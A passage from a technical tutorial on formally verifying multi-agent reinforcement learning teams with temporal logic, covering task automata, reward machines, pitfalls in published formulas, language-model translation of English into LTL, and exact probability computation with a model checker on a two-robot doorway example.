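P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, ℓ(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

In the product, the environment moves as before and the automaton updates its state after each move. The doorway example has 12 pairs of positions and four automaton states, giving 48 combinations, but the robots can reach only a few of them. Merging all accepted states into one and all failed states into another leaves 13: (L, R) before the press, ten pairs of positions after it, and the two merged states. The staged formula then reduces to reaching any product state in which the automaton has accepted.

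A verifier always needs q to determine whether a run through the doorway is a success or a violation. The policies need q only to succeed, so a team whose networks never receive it can still be checked on the product, where each network gives the same output in (s, 1) and (s, 2).

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) defines the product for a Markov game with several automata, each belonging to a group of agents. Each automaton starts in its initial state and reads the labels of each state the game enters, so it never reads the labels of the game's first state. If A starts on the plate, this counts as a press under the formula but not in the product. Starting the automaton in δ(q₀, ℓ(s₀)) instead of q₀ fixes this.

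Programs often avoid building the full product. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the automaton's state at each step from the observed labels. This is enough to run or test a policy, but an exact calculation over all runs must cover every reachable pair of environment state and automaton state.

### Tasks that finish and tasks that recur

A run that satisfies the two-stage task does so after finitely many steps, and later steps cannot change the verdict. A violation may never become final, because two robots that wait forever stay in state 1 without reaching "failed". A deadline or a fixed episode length gives those runs a final verdict too.

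For runs that end, engineers often use LTLf, which is LTL interpreted over finite runs. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state when the run stops, but the automaton can leave that state if the run continues. For "reach *done* and never crash, even later", the automaton accepts once the robots have arrived, but it must keep a transition from there to "failed" in case they collide afterwards. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2025) assumes that an automaton that has accepted stays accepting. This works for tasks that are complete once the robots reach a goal, but it cannot express a requirement that they stay safe afterwards.

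Other tasks never finish. A patrol might have to satisfy G F *plate* ∧ G F *door*, so that A keeps pressing the plate and the robots keep using the doorway. No finite run can show whether the patrol satisfies this formula, because the patrol could still stop or resume later. The usual tool is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. The patrol's automaton advances when *plate* holds, then when *door* holds, then passes through an accepting state and starts again. If an automaton with finitely many states has an accepting path, it has one shaped like a lasso, with a first stretch that leads to a loop through an accepting state. Guo and colleagues' 2025 method searches for lassos to find which labels the agent should reach or avoid next.

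When a task recurs, the "sequenced patrolling" formula of Menghi and colleagues, G F(*plate* ∧ F *door*) in this example, is equivalent to the patrol with no order. This is because if both events happen infinitely often, some *door* always follows every *plate*. A formula that requires a new press before each crossing must forbid *door* between one crossing and the next press. *SpecMAGIC* has an operator for this, EachReq, which treats consecutive steps in the doorway as one crossing, so a slow robot does not need a second press halfway through.

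Time limits make it possible to detect violations in a finite run. *MightyPPL* (2025) includes a timed patrol in which a robot must visit a list of locations in order within every window of m time units. If the robot breaks this rule, it does so within some finite window, but no finite run can prove that it will always follow the rule.

The stronger specification "eventually always *done*" requires the robots to arrive and stay. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express it, because the run so far does not determine which arrival is the last. Hammond and colleagues use limit-deterministic automata, in which a single jump represents a guess that the robots have arrived for good. If the robots leave after the jump, the automaton rejects the run. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action that the agents can choose. If the finished policies do not include this choice, a verifier can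 use a deterministic automaton with a more complex acceptance rule, such as a Rabin automaton.

### Reward machines and SPECTRL

A reward machine is a task automaton that also gives a reward on each transition. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, proposed it so that a learning algorithm could use the structure of a task as well as the numerical rewards. *RM-VLM* (2026) gives the machine one accepting and one rejecting state, and the episode ends when the machine reaches either. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the rejecting state for failures from which the agent cannot recover. The table for the two-stage task becomes a reward machine if the move to "accepted" gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0.

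The average total reward is then the probability of success, if the learner does not discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a team that always succeeds at step 50 scores only about 0.61. A verifier should therefore take the stages from the reward machine, but not treat the learner's score as a probability.

Reward machines can express any regular language, including loops and counting. LTLf can express only some of these languages. If a second press switched the light off, the team would need an odd number of presses before crossing. A two-state automaton can track whether the number is odd, but no LTLf formula over *plate* and *door* can express this requirement.

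Some reward machines have no failed state. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) defines transitions only for events that advance or undo progress, and all other events leave the state unchanged. In a two-stage machine of this kind, entering the doorway early would have no effect, so the machine would accept the run in which B crosses before the press. This matches the second formula in the first table, not the third. The missing failed state is harmless in the paper's own example because coloured regions block the agents until a teammate presses the right button. A warning light would not prevent early entry, so there the omission changes the requirement. The paper's machine also processes simultaneous events one at a time in no particular order, so if it had a failed state, a press and an entry in the same step could count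 as either a success or a failure.

Tracking a deadline requires a clock as well as the current stage. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) adds clock values to the machine's memory so that it can handle timed formulas. If the doorway robots had to finish within 20 steps of the press, the product would have to store the number of steps left, and the ten pairs of positions in stage two would become up to 200 states.

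SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describes, looks more like a program. It has four constructs: "achieve b", "φ ensuring b", "φ₁; φ₂" for one task after another, and "φ₁ or φ₂" for a choice. The two-stage task is

(achieve *plate* ensuring ¬*door*); (achieve *done* ensuring ¬*crash*).

This is slightly stricter than the until formula. "Ensuring" covers the step on which a stage ends, so B must not enter the doorway in the same step as the press. The second stage also starts one step after the first ends, so "achieve a; achieve b" needs b at a later step than a, while a single state in which both are true satisfies F(a ∧ F b). SPECTRL has no loops, so it cannot describe a patrol.

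The SPECTRL compiler turns a specification into a "task monitor", an automaton that also stores how well the run has met each condition. When a stage could end at several points, as in the battery example, the policy chooses which one counts. A run satisfies the specification if *some* series of choices leads to success. A check that follows only the policy's own choices can miss successful runs, so it gives a lower bound on the true success rate.

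### Who performs each stage

A team formula can name the agent for each stage or leave the choice open. In the doorway example, the label *plate* means "A is on the plate". If either robot could press the plate, the label would mean "A or B is on the plate", and the automaton would stay the same.

The choice matters more when one agent has to perform several stages. "Eventually someone picks up a parcel, and then eventually someone delivers one" is true even if robot 1 picks up a parcel and keeps it while robot 2 delivers a different one. To require that the same robot does both, the formula must be written once for each robot and the copies joined by "or": F(*pick*₁ ∧ F *drop*₁) ∨ F(*pick*₂ ∧ F *drop*₂). A formula that listed every way of assigning five stages to three agents would need 3⁵ = 243 alternatives.

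*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) describes a maze task in which a knight, a king and a rook move like chess pieces and press coloured plates to open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. On one route, the team must press the yellow plate twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. The second time, the rook stands on it while the knight holds down the blue plate, because the last gate opens only while both plates are down. Klukas and Neary number each event by the stage in which it occurs, so that different agents can take the two yellow presses, which a single label "yellow" would tie together. They also list which assignments are legal. The knight, for example, cannot take both of the final presses, because it cannot stand on two plates at once.

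In the setting of Yalcinkaya and colleagues, each agent receives its own task as an automaton, such as "reach token 6 and then token 8", and the team succeeds if every automaton accepts. The agents still depend on one another, because one may have to stand on a button to hold a door open for another. The tasks can be assigned differently on each run. Four agents with four tasks have 24 possible assignments, and a verdict for one does not carry over to the others.

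### Stages in parallel

A chain suits stages that follow one another, but teams often work on several at once. After the press, A and B each have to cross, in either order. One way to write this is to give each robot a small automaton and combine the two. Each automaton waits for *plate* and then for its own robot's crossing, *A across* or *B across*.

Klukas and Neary combine the two automata by the standard rule, parallel composition. If both automata list an event, they must take it together, and if only one lists it, that one moves alone. Both list *plate*, so it is a synchronisation point. The combined automaton goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on *plate*, then through either (2, 1) or (1, 2) to (2, 2). It uses only five of the nine possible pairs because neither robot's automaton can pass *plate* without the other.

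The combined automaton can become very large as the team grows. For the *SpecMAGIC* tasks, it averaged about 99 states for three agents and 1,789 for five. For ten agents, Guo and colleagues could not build the full automaton, which had more than 118,000 states. Their method avoids building it by using the separate parts to look for one workable plan. However, checking a fixed team exactly still means tracking every combination of stages that its runs can reach.

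Some stages require several agents to act at the same time. In the buttons task of Neary and colleagues, agent 1 presses a yellow button so that agent 2 can reach a green one. Pressing the green button lets agent 3 reach a red button, which agents 2 and 3 must press together before agent 1 can reach the goal. The machine has eight states, and its events include each agent stepping off the red button, because an agent that leaves too soon undoes its part of the stage.

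*SpecMAGIC* has two operators for counting agents. Sync requires at least m agents to satisfy a condition at the same step, and Async requires at least m to satisfy it at any time, not necessarily together. Negating Sync sets a capacity limit, so "never two robots in the doorway at once" is G ¬*crash*. Both operators are shorthand for ordinary LTL, but the full formulas can be long. For example, "at least seven of ten agents visit magenta" expands into 120 alternatives, one for each group of seven.

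### When an agent cannot see the stage

B starts in the right-hand room and may not be able to see the plate. A policy has to act the same way after identical observations, so B needs to observe something that can happen only after the press. This could be the warning light, or it could be A coming through the doorway if A never enters without pressing. If B can't keep observing this sign, it must also remember it.

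Suppose B has no such sign and has to cross first. If A always presses at step 1, B can count steps. If A presses at each step with probability 0.5 until it succeeds, B can only wait and guess. After seven steps, the light is still off with probability 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, so B can meet a threshold of 0.99 by waiting that long. But no policy for B makes the crossing safe with probability 1.

Neary and colleagues test for this problem before training. They give each agent a local event set, which contains the events it performs or is told about, and derive its local machine by merging the stages that those events don't distinguish. Agent 1's set in the buttons task contains only the yellow button, the red button and the goal, so its local machine treats the work in between as a single stage. They then check that the combined local machines are bisimilar to the team's machine. *Decentralizing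 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines bisimilarity by three conditions: the two machines start in matching states, every event possible in one is possible in the other and leads to matching states, and matching states agree on whether the task is complete.

If B's event set leaves out *plate*, the doorway task fails this test. B's local machine merges the stages before and after the press, so the combined machine lets B cross at the start, but the team's machine does not. The 2025 paper also has a more relaxed test that accounts for which event orders the environment allows. If the plate opened a real gate instead of turning on a light, B could not cross early, and the doorway task could pass.

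Klukas and Neary avoid the search for suitable event sets by giving each numbered event its own three-state automaton, which records whether the team may need the event later, needs it now, or no longer needs it. They prove that these small automata always combine into the original, but the proof assumes that every state has a path to completion, so the original cannot include a failed state. The environment or a separate check would therefore have to enforce the ban on entering the doorway early. Their teams also carry out one event at a time while the other agents idle, so crossings that could overlap happen one after another.

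Telling an agent which stage of the task it is in does not help if the agent cannot recognise its goal. Guo and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that an agent with only "blue" sensors cannot learn to reach a green region if the regions move at random between runs.

In *SpecMAGIC*, a central planner assigns each robot its current subtask, so the robots do not have to infer the stage. A verifier must therefore check the planner too. If the planner assigns B its crossing too early, the team can violate the formula even though B's network carries out its subtask perfectly.

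## Testing the formula before testing the policies

A model checker can compute the probability of a formula exactly, but the result can still mislead if the formula does not mean what its author intended. Two published checks of multi-agent teams contain such formulas, and in both cases one hand-written run is enough to show the problem.

### A query that does not fix the order

In the paper on turn-based games, Gross trained two agents to play tic-tac-toe and asked whether agent 2 marks the three cells of the middle row in a particular order. The query was

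P(((cell10 = 0 U cell10 = 2) U cell12 = 2) U cell11 = 2),

where 0 stands for an empty cell and 2 for agent 2's mark. The model checker returned 1.0, and Gross concluded that agent 2 marks cell 10 first, then cell 12, then cell 11.

In another run, agent 2 marks them in the reverse order: 11, 12, 10. The table shows the value of each part of the formula, evaluated from the given step onwards, and omits agent 1's moves.

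| Step | Agent 2's cells | cell10 = 0 U cell10 = 2 | (cell10 = 0 U cell10 = 2) U cell12 = 2 | cell11 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | true | true | false |
| 1 | 11 | true | true | true |
| 2 | 11, 12 | true | true | true |
| 3 | 11, 12, 10 | true | true | true |

The outermost until operator holds if the last column is true at some step and the column before it is true at every earlier step. The last column becomes true at step 1 and the column before it is true at step 0, so the run satisfies the formula.

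The left-hand side of each outer until is itself a statement about the future. At step 0, "cell 10 stays empty until agent 2 marks it" is already true, because agent 2 marks it at step 3. Marks in tic-tac-toe are permanent, so if agent 2 ends up with all three cells, both inner untils are true from the start, and all six orders satisfy the query. On a board that starts empty, the query is true exactly when agent 2 eventually marks all three cells. The value 1.0 therefore proves that agent 2 completes the middle row with probability 1. The agent may well do it in the order Gross gives, but this query can't show that.

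The repair puts each later stage on the right of an until, as in the staged doorway formula. With a, b and c for agent 2's marks in cells 10, 12 and 11, the repaired formula is

(¬b ∧ ¬c) U (a ∧ (¬c U (b ∧ F c))).

The reverse run now fails at step 1, where c becomes true before a. Of the six orders, only 10, 12, 11 passes.

### An implication that nothing triggers

One of the 18 drone properties that Farooq and Iqbal check, labelled C3, is about communication. When a drone finds a target, its teammates should learn of it:

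P≥0.85[F(*found* ⇒ F *team aware*)].

An implication is true whenever its premise is false. The outer "eventually" requires the implication to hold at only one step, so a single step with nothing found satisfies the formula. The formula can fail only on a run where *found* is true at every step and *team aware* is true at none. Replacing the outer "eventually" with "always" gives what was presumably the intended property.

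| Run | Published C3 | With "always" outside |
|---|---|---|
| No drone ever finds a target | true | true |
| A drone finds a target at step 5 and its teammates never learn of it | true | false |
| A drone finds a target at step 5 and its teammates learn of it at step 8 | true | true |

The two neighbouring properties, which concern sending and receiving messages, begin with "always", so its omission here looks like a slip. Farooq and Iqbal count C3 among the properties their team satisfies. That result establishes little, and how little depends on the exact encoding of *found*, which they leave to supplementary material. If *found* is true only at the moment of discovery, a team that never communicates would pass on practically every run. If it stays true afterwards, such a team can fail, but only on runs that begin with a target already in view.

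The repair does not remove the problem in the first row of the table. If no drone finds anything, the property is true whether or not the drones communicate. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) illustrates it with the requirement that the system eventually acknowledges every request, which any system satisfies if it never produces a request.

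*LASA* (2025) uses a mechanical test on hardware designs to check whether a formula holds only vacuously. The test replaces one part of the formula with "true" and then with "false", and checks whether the verdict changes. Suppose the doorway team satisfies G(*plate* ⇒ F *done*), "whenever A presses the plate, the robots eventually exchange rooms". With "true" in place of F *done*, the formula holds for any team. With "false", it becomes G ¬*plate*. If the team satisfies that too, A never presses the plate, and the original formula holds whether or not the robots ever exchange rooms.

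A formula can hold with high probability but mostly vacuously, because its premise is rarely true. If A presses the plate in 10% of runs and the team never finishes in those runs, G(*plate* ⇒ F *done*) has probability 0.9. That clears a threshold of 0.85, although the team fails whenever A presses the plate. Computing the probability of F *plate* and the success rate among only the runs where the plate is pressed reveals the problem.

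A formula can contain a condition that never affects whether the formula holds, whatever the system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the STL formula F[0,10]((*speed* > 100) ∨ F[0,10](*speed* > 80)). The first condition never matters, because any speed above 100 is also above 80. A tool can find such faults before any policy exists. *STLSat* (2026) presents a program that decides whether any signal satisfies an STL formula, and notes that earlier work had reduced checks for vacuity and redundancy to questions of this kind.

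### What the end of an episode changes

As the doorway runs showed, robots that wait forever satisfy G ¬*crash*, and a crash on the way back does not violate ¬*crash* U *done*. Another problem depends on when the simulator stops.

LTLf is the usual choice when a simulator stops every run after a fixed number of steps. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, compares it with ordinary LTL. In LTLf, "eventually" means before the run ends and "always" means until the run ends, so shortening the episodes makes a team look safer and less capable. If episodes stop at step 20, a team that would finish at step 25 fails F *done*, and a team that would crash at step 21 passes G ¬*crash*.

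Finite runs also change the meaning of recurring tasks, because "eventually always *done*" (F G *done*) and "always eventually *done*" (G F *done*) both reduce to "*done* at the last step". Suppose both robots have crossed by step 4 and A then steps into the doorway and back forever, so that *done* holds only at even steps from step 4 onwards. On the infinite run, G F *done* is true and F G *done* is false. On a finite run, both are true if the run stops at step 20 and false if it stops at step 21.

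The cut-off also affects the repaired C3. Farooq and Iqbal's episodes end at the 200-step limit or as soon as the team has captured every target. A drone that finds a target on the last step leaves its teammates no time to hear of it, so a team that communicates well can still violate the property. A fairer version is

G(*found* ⇒ F≤10(*team aware* ∨ *end*)),

where *found* marks the moment of discovery and *end* the last step. The limit of ten steps comes from the paper's own definition of *team aware*. Without a limit, every run would satisfy the formula, because every episode ends. Another property on their list, L6, seems to have just this defect. It requires "eventually *terminal*" with probability 1, and if *terminal* means that the episode is over, no team can fail it.

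Tools also disagree about how to evaluate "next *p*" at the last step. In the finite logic it is false, because no next state exists. Another common convention, which Bauer and Haslum study in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, repeats the last state forever. Suppose the rule is G(*plate* ⇒ X ¬*door*), "after a press, the doorway is empty at the next step", and a recording stops just as A reaches the plate with the doorway empty. The recording violates the rule under the first convention and satisfies it under the second. Bauer and Haslum show that repeating the last state preserves all the usual equivalences of LTL. The finite logic loses some of them. For example, ¬X *p* and X ¬*p* agree on every infinite run but differ at the last step of a finite one. Simplifying a formula with the usual equivalences can therefore change whether a recorded episode satisfies it under the finite logic.

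Ending a run can be a deliberate part of the requirement. In an example from Greenman and colleagues, a philosopher must eat her ice cream before it melts. If the run ends when the ice cream melts, "whenever she wants to eat, she eventually does" is already the right formula. On an infinite run, the formula needs an extra proposition for "melted" and three more clauses.

### Testing a formula on runs

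Reading a formula carefully is a poor safeguard, even for specialists. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave short exercises to 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. The researchers got 28% of their answers wrong when translating English into LTL, and 15% wrong when translating LTL into English. Their most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". The later survey of finite-run logic found errors in about a third of the formulas written by people from a symposium on that subject. Judging a robot's behaviour from a specification is no easier. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish a game of capture-the-flag, and their average accuracy was 45%.

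*Little Tricky Logic* describes G(*Red*) U ¬*Red* as unsatisfiable, but a run whose first state is not red satisfies it, because an until can end at the first step.

Concrete runs help catch such mistakes because a program can evaluate the formula on them, and the author only has to say which runs are acceptable. It helps to write the runs before the formula. One should be a clear success, and the others can each differ from it in one way. In the task where A must press the plate before anyone enters the doorway, suppose the author also wants the light to come on first and no collisions at any time. The formula under test is ¬*door* U (*plate* ∧ (¬*crash* U *done*)).

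| Run | Wanted | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A presses, then the robots cross one at a time and stay | pass | pass |
| B crosses before A presses | fail | fail |
| A presses, then both wait for ever | fail | fail |
| A presses, then both enter the doorway together | fail | fail |
| B enters the doorway in the same step as A presses, then both cross safely | fail | pass |
| A presses, both cross safely, then they collide on the way back | fail | pass |

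The last two rows show two separate faults. The formula (¬*door* U (*plate* ∧ ¬*door* ∧ F *done*)) ∧ G ¬*crash* fixes both and gives the intended verdict in every row.

A hand-written list covers only the failures its author thought of, so it helps to have software propose runs too. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates a signal that satisfies a given formula. If the signal looks wrong, the user revises the formula and tries again. The logicians who wrote the paper needed several rounds of this to write their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations. When two people have written the same requirement independently, an automaton tool can also decide whether their formulas are equivalent and, if not, search for a run that satisfies one but not the other.

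The next test is to give the verifier a deliberately bad policy. Farooq and Iqbal's drones have a "stay" action, so one such policy is for the whole team never to move. If no two drones start in the same cell, this team never collides and never leaves the grid. It also divides the work evenly, since no drone does any. It would therefore pass the collision, boundary and balanced-effort properties, as well as L6, but fail the properties that require captures. A motionless team should pass a safety property, so the collision and boundary properties are not at fault, but passing them is weak evidence of a good policy unless a completion property is checked too. In the tic-tac-toe case, a scripted agent that fills the row in the wrong order against a passive opponent would have scored 1.0 and revealed the flaw in the query.

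### Translating English into temporal logic

Much recent work uses language models to write formulas. The weakest guarantee such work offers is that the output is a valid formula. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, provide this guarantee by using a small classifier that chooses among allowed symbols instead of generating text. They point out that we can only estimate whether a valid formula is also the intended one. The tic-tac-toe query and C3 are both valid formulas, so this guarantee would not rule out either of them.

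Their estimates include two of the strongest current models, with the program Spot checking whether each translation is logically equivalent to a reference formula.

| Translator | Robot errands | Nested formulas over five colours | Commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

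All three do worst on nested formulas, and staged tasks need nesting.

Translators can also get the operators right but attach them to the wrong propositions. *GinSign* (2025) tested an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, in three domains. Lang2LTL produced the right operator structure every time, but only 39% to 74% of its formulas were correct when the propositions also had to match those of the target system. GinSign's method raised that to between 93% and 98%. Accuracy is harder to measure for requirements about what a group of agents can bring about together. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether two such formulas agree, partly because a correct translation may give the agents or propositions different names. Its scores therefore depend on how reliably that model judges.

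Two methods also bound the rate of wrong translations. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it queries a language model ten times with the same question and keeps every answer whose frequency meets a cut-off calibrated on examples with known correct formulas. If more than one answer remains, a second model narrows the choice, and if that fails, a person decides. With a target of 99%, 99.24% of the translations were correct, and a person had to help with 4% of the formulas. The guarantee assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and that the person picks the right answer whenever it is among the options.

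The system in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) can decline to answer. It translates each formula back into English and compares it with the instruction. It also translates the instruction five times to see whether the results agree. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since in the STL tests with GPT-5.2, 37.5% of the translations that came out the same every time were still wrong. Calibration then limits the average share of all instructions, including declined ones, for which the system accepts a wrong formula. With a limit of 10%, it accepted 34.7% of the STL translations, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. On plain LTL, where the translator was wrong more than half the time, the system accepted nothing at that limit.

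Both guarantees compare the output with a reference formula, and the choice of reference is sometimes arbitrary. Wang and colleagues found that their benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting references. Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss an instruction to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" making a delivery. This could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or that it starts only at street 4. They counted the first reading as correct and the second as an error, so a user who meant the second would get the wrong formula from a translation that counts as a success.

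A reference formula can also be wrong however the instruction is read. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", Sundarsingh and colleagues give F(*red box picked up* ∧ F(*in storage* ∧ *put down*)), where *put down* is true whenever the robot releases anything. A robot satisfies this formula if it picks up the red box, drops it in a corridor and then leaves a bottle in storage. A translator that reproduced the formula would count as correct, and a verifier could then correctly prove that the robot always satisfies it.

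The English instruction may also be incomplete. If someone asks for the doorway robots to "change rooms without colliding on the way", ¬*crash* U *done* is a faithful translation. If that person also needed the robots to stay apart afterwards, that condition was not in the instruction.

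## Computing the exact probability for a fixed team

A program can compute the exact probability that a fixed team satisfies a formula. An engineer first writes a model of the environment that gives the probability of every outcome of every joint action. The program then queries the agents' networks in each state the team can reach and records the possible next states and their probabilities. This produces the induced Markov chain. If the task has stages, the program combines the chain with the task automaton. It then solves a set of linear equations, one for each state whose probability is not already known to be 0 or 1.

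The solver is usually a probabilistic model checker such as the free program Storm. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to trained networks. It calls the policy as an external function and uses only the action returned, so the network can have any number of layers. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of check to language models that choose actions.

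### The chain for the doorway

To keep the equations short, one step in the doorway example now covers a whole crossing. A robot that enters the doorway comes out on the far side in the same step unless it collides. The floor is slippery, so actions have uncertain results, but the networks are deterministic. They choose (forward, wait) in *start* and (wait, forward) in *A across*.

| State | What happens | Next state | Probability |
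|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | A crosses | *A across* | 0.90 |
| | A slips and nothing changes | *start* | 0.08 |
| | B slides into the doorway as A enters | *crash* | 0.02 |
| *A across* | B crosses | *done* | 0.95 |
| | B slips and stays where it is | *A across* | 0.04 |
| | A slides back into the doorway as B enters | *crash* | 0.01 |

The full model of the environment is larger than this chain. It has four joint actions in *start*, some of which lead to a state where B has crossed and A has not. This team never sends B first, so the program never creates that state.

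The program must also recognise states that it has already built, or it would never stop. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) let the user define when two states are equal, and they warn that the definition must include everything that matters. If the definition left out whether A has pressed the plate, the program would treat the states before and after the press as the same. If it included a variable that can grow without limit, such as a count of all steps so far, the program might keep producing new states and never finish.

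### Solving for the probability of success

Let x(s) be the probability that a run from state s satisfies ¬*crash* U *done*. There are three cases:

- x(s) = 1 if *done* holds in s.
- x(s) = 0 if *crash* holds in s, or if no path leads from s to *done* without a crash.
- Otherwise, x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · x(s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The third case averages the chances of success from the next states, weighted by how likely each one is. For the doorway it gives two equations:

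x(*A across*) = 0.95 · 1 + 0.04 · x(*A across*) + 0.01 · 0

x(*start*) = 0.90 · x(*A across*) + 0.08 · x(*start*) + 0.02 · 0

The first equation gives x(*A across*) = 0.95/0.96, or about 0.9896. Putting that into the second gives x(*start*) = 0.90 × 0.9896/0.92, or about 0.9681. The team therefore meets a threshold of 0.95 but not one of 0.99.

The 3.2% chance of failure comes entirely from collisions, since the chance of slipping forever is zero. About two-thirds of it comes from the first crossing, where the chance of a crash before A gets across is 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. An engineer who wanted to reach 0.99 would have to start by making that crossing safer.

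In the second case, the averaging rule may not determine a unique value. If the networks had a standoff state in which both robots wait forever, the rule would give x = 1 · x for that state, which every number satisfies. The program therefore searches the chain for states with no route to *done* and sets their probabilities to zero before solving any equations.

"Exact" means that the calculation covers every run of the model, whereas sampled runs can only estimate the same probability. The arithmetic is often still approximate, which matters when the probability is very close to the threshold. Storm's default precision is one in a million. Volk and colleagues show the effect of a looser setting on a children's board game in which the players cooperate to collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. With the best strategy, the players win with probability 0.631, but Storm returned 0.582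 when the precision was set to 0.1. At the default setting, three different algorithms agreed to within one in a million.

Once the chain exists, the same program can compute other quantities for the team, such as the average length of a doorway run, which is 2.1 steps. Volk and colleagues computed that the best strategy for winning the board game collects all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a strategy aimed at cherries. Storm can also compute conditional probabilities, such as the chance of success among only those runs in which A presses the plate. Engineers need these when a formula might hold mostly because its premise is rarely true.

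### Adding a deadline or a stage

For a bounded until, the program starts from zero steps and works up. With no steps left, only *done* counts as success. With k steps left, a state's probability is the weighted average of its next states' probabilities with k − 1 steps left.

| Steps allowed | From *A across* | From *start* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9880 | 0.8550 |
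| 3 | 0.9895 | 0.9576 |
| 4 | 0.9896 | 0.9672 |
| no limit | 0.9896 | 0.9681 |

The entry 0.9576, for instance, is 0.90 × 0.9880 + 0.08 × 0.8550. A team that must exchange rooms with probability 0.95 fails if it has two steps, because it has no time to recover from a single slip, and passes if it has three.

The same table shows how value iteration, a common solver, works when there is no deadline. It computes row after row until the numbers settle. If it stops too early, it returns a number that is too low, as in the board game.

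Now suppose A must press the plate before anyone enters the doorway. While the plate is unpressed, each step has a 0.95 chance that A presses it and returns, a 0.04 chance that nothing changes, and a 0.01 chance that both robots slide into the doorway and collide. The positions in *start* now occur in two situations with different probabilities, so the program needs the automaton's state as well. The product chain has five states:

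| Product state | Next states |
|---|---|
| (*start*, stage 1) | (*start*, stage 2) 0.95; same state 0.04; failed 0.01 |
| (*start*, stage 2) | (*A across*, stage 2) 0.90; same state 0.08; failed 0.02 |
| (*A across*, stage 2) | accepted 0.95; same state 0.04; failed 0.01 |
| accepted | accepted 1 |
| failed | failed 1 |

The goal is now "accepted" instead of *done*. The new equation, x = 0.95 × 0.9681 + 0.04 · x, gives x = 0.9580. The extra stage lowers the team's probability of success by about one percentage point, but the team still passes the 0.95 threshold. With a deadline, the team needs more time than before. It finishes all three moves within four steps with probability 0.942, and within five with probability 0.957.

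In this example, the answer is the product of the chances of completing the two stages, 0.9896 × 0.9681, because stage 2 always begins in the same state. If A could end the first stage in several places, some better than others for the crossing, multiplying two averages could give the wrong result. The equations on the product chain give the correct probability in either case.

### Teams that take turns

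Gross presented the turn-based method at a conference in 2023 and posted the paper online in January 2025. Its joint policy wrapper lets Storm treat the whole team as a single policy.

In the three-agent coin game, the agents collide with probability 0.36, a risk that is easy to miss if one looks only at how many coins they collect. The chain for this game had only 199 states and 275 transitions, so at least 123 of the states must have a single possible successor.

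The paper's largest teams play a bandit game, a standard toy problem in which an agent chooses between options with different payoffs. Gross checked more than 100 trained agents this way. Checking the full model, which includes every possible action, stopped at 23 agents and 100,663,296 states.

This fairly demonstrates that building only the reachable part saves memory, but it is weak evidence about robots. With 100 bandit agents, the chain had exactly 100 states, one per agent, because each agent makes its fixed choice and passes the turn on, leaving hardly anything for later states to record. Agents that move change the state of the world each time. Suppose ten robots each drive down their own corridor of ten cells and sometimes slip. Any robot can be in any cell while the others are anywhere in theirs, so the chain has up to 10¹⁰ combinations of positions, even though every network is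 deterministic. If the robots also have to react to one another, the corridors can't be analyzed separately.

The paper also includes a harder test, a full battle from the video game Pokémon, which timed out after 24 hours even though it had only two sides. I think that result is a better guide than the bandits to what happens when each move changes what the opponent faces next.

Turn-taking also changes which accidents are possible. Two robots that move at the same moment can both find the doorway empty and enter it. If they take turns, the second robot moves after the first has entered, so they collide only if the second drives into an occupied doorway. A turn-based model of robots that move simultaneously could therefore leave out the most likely crash.

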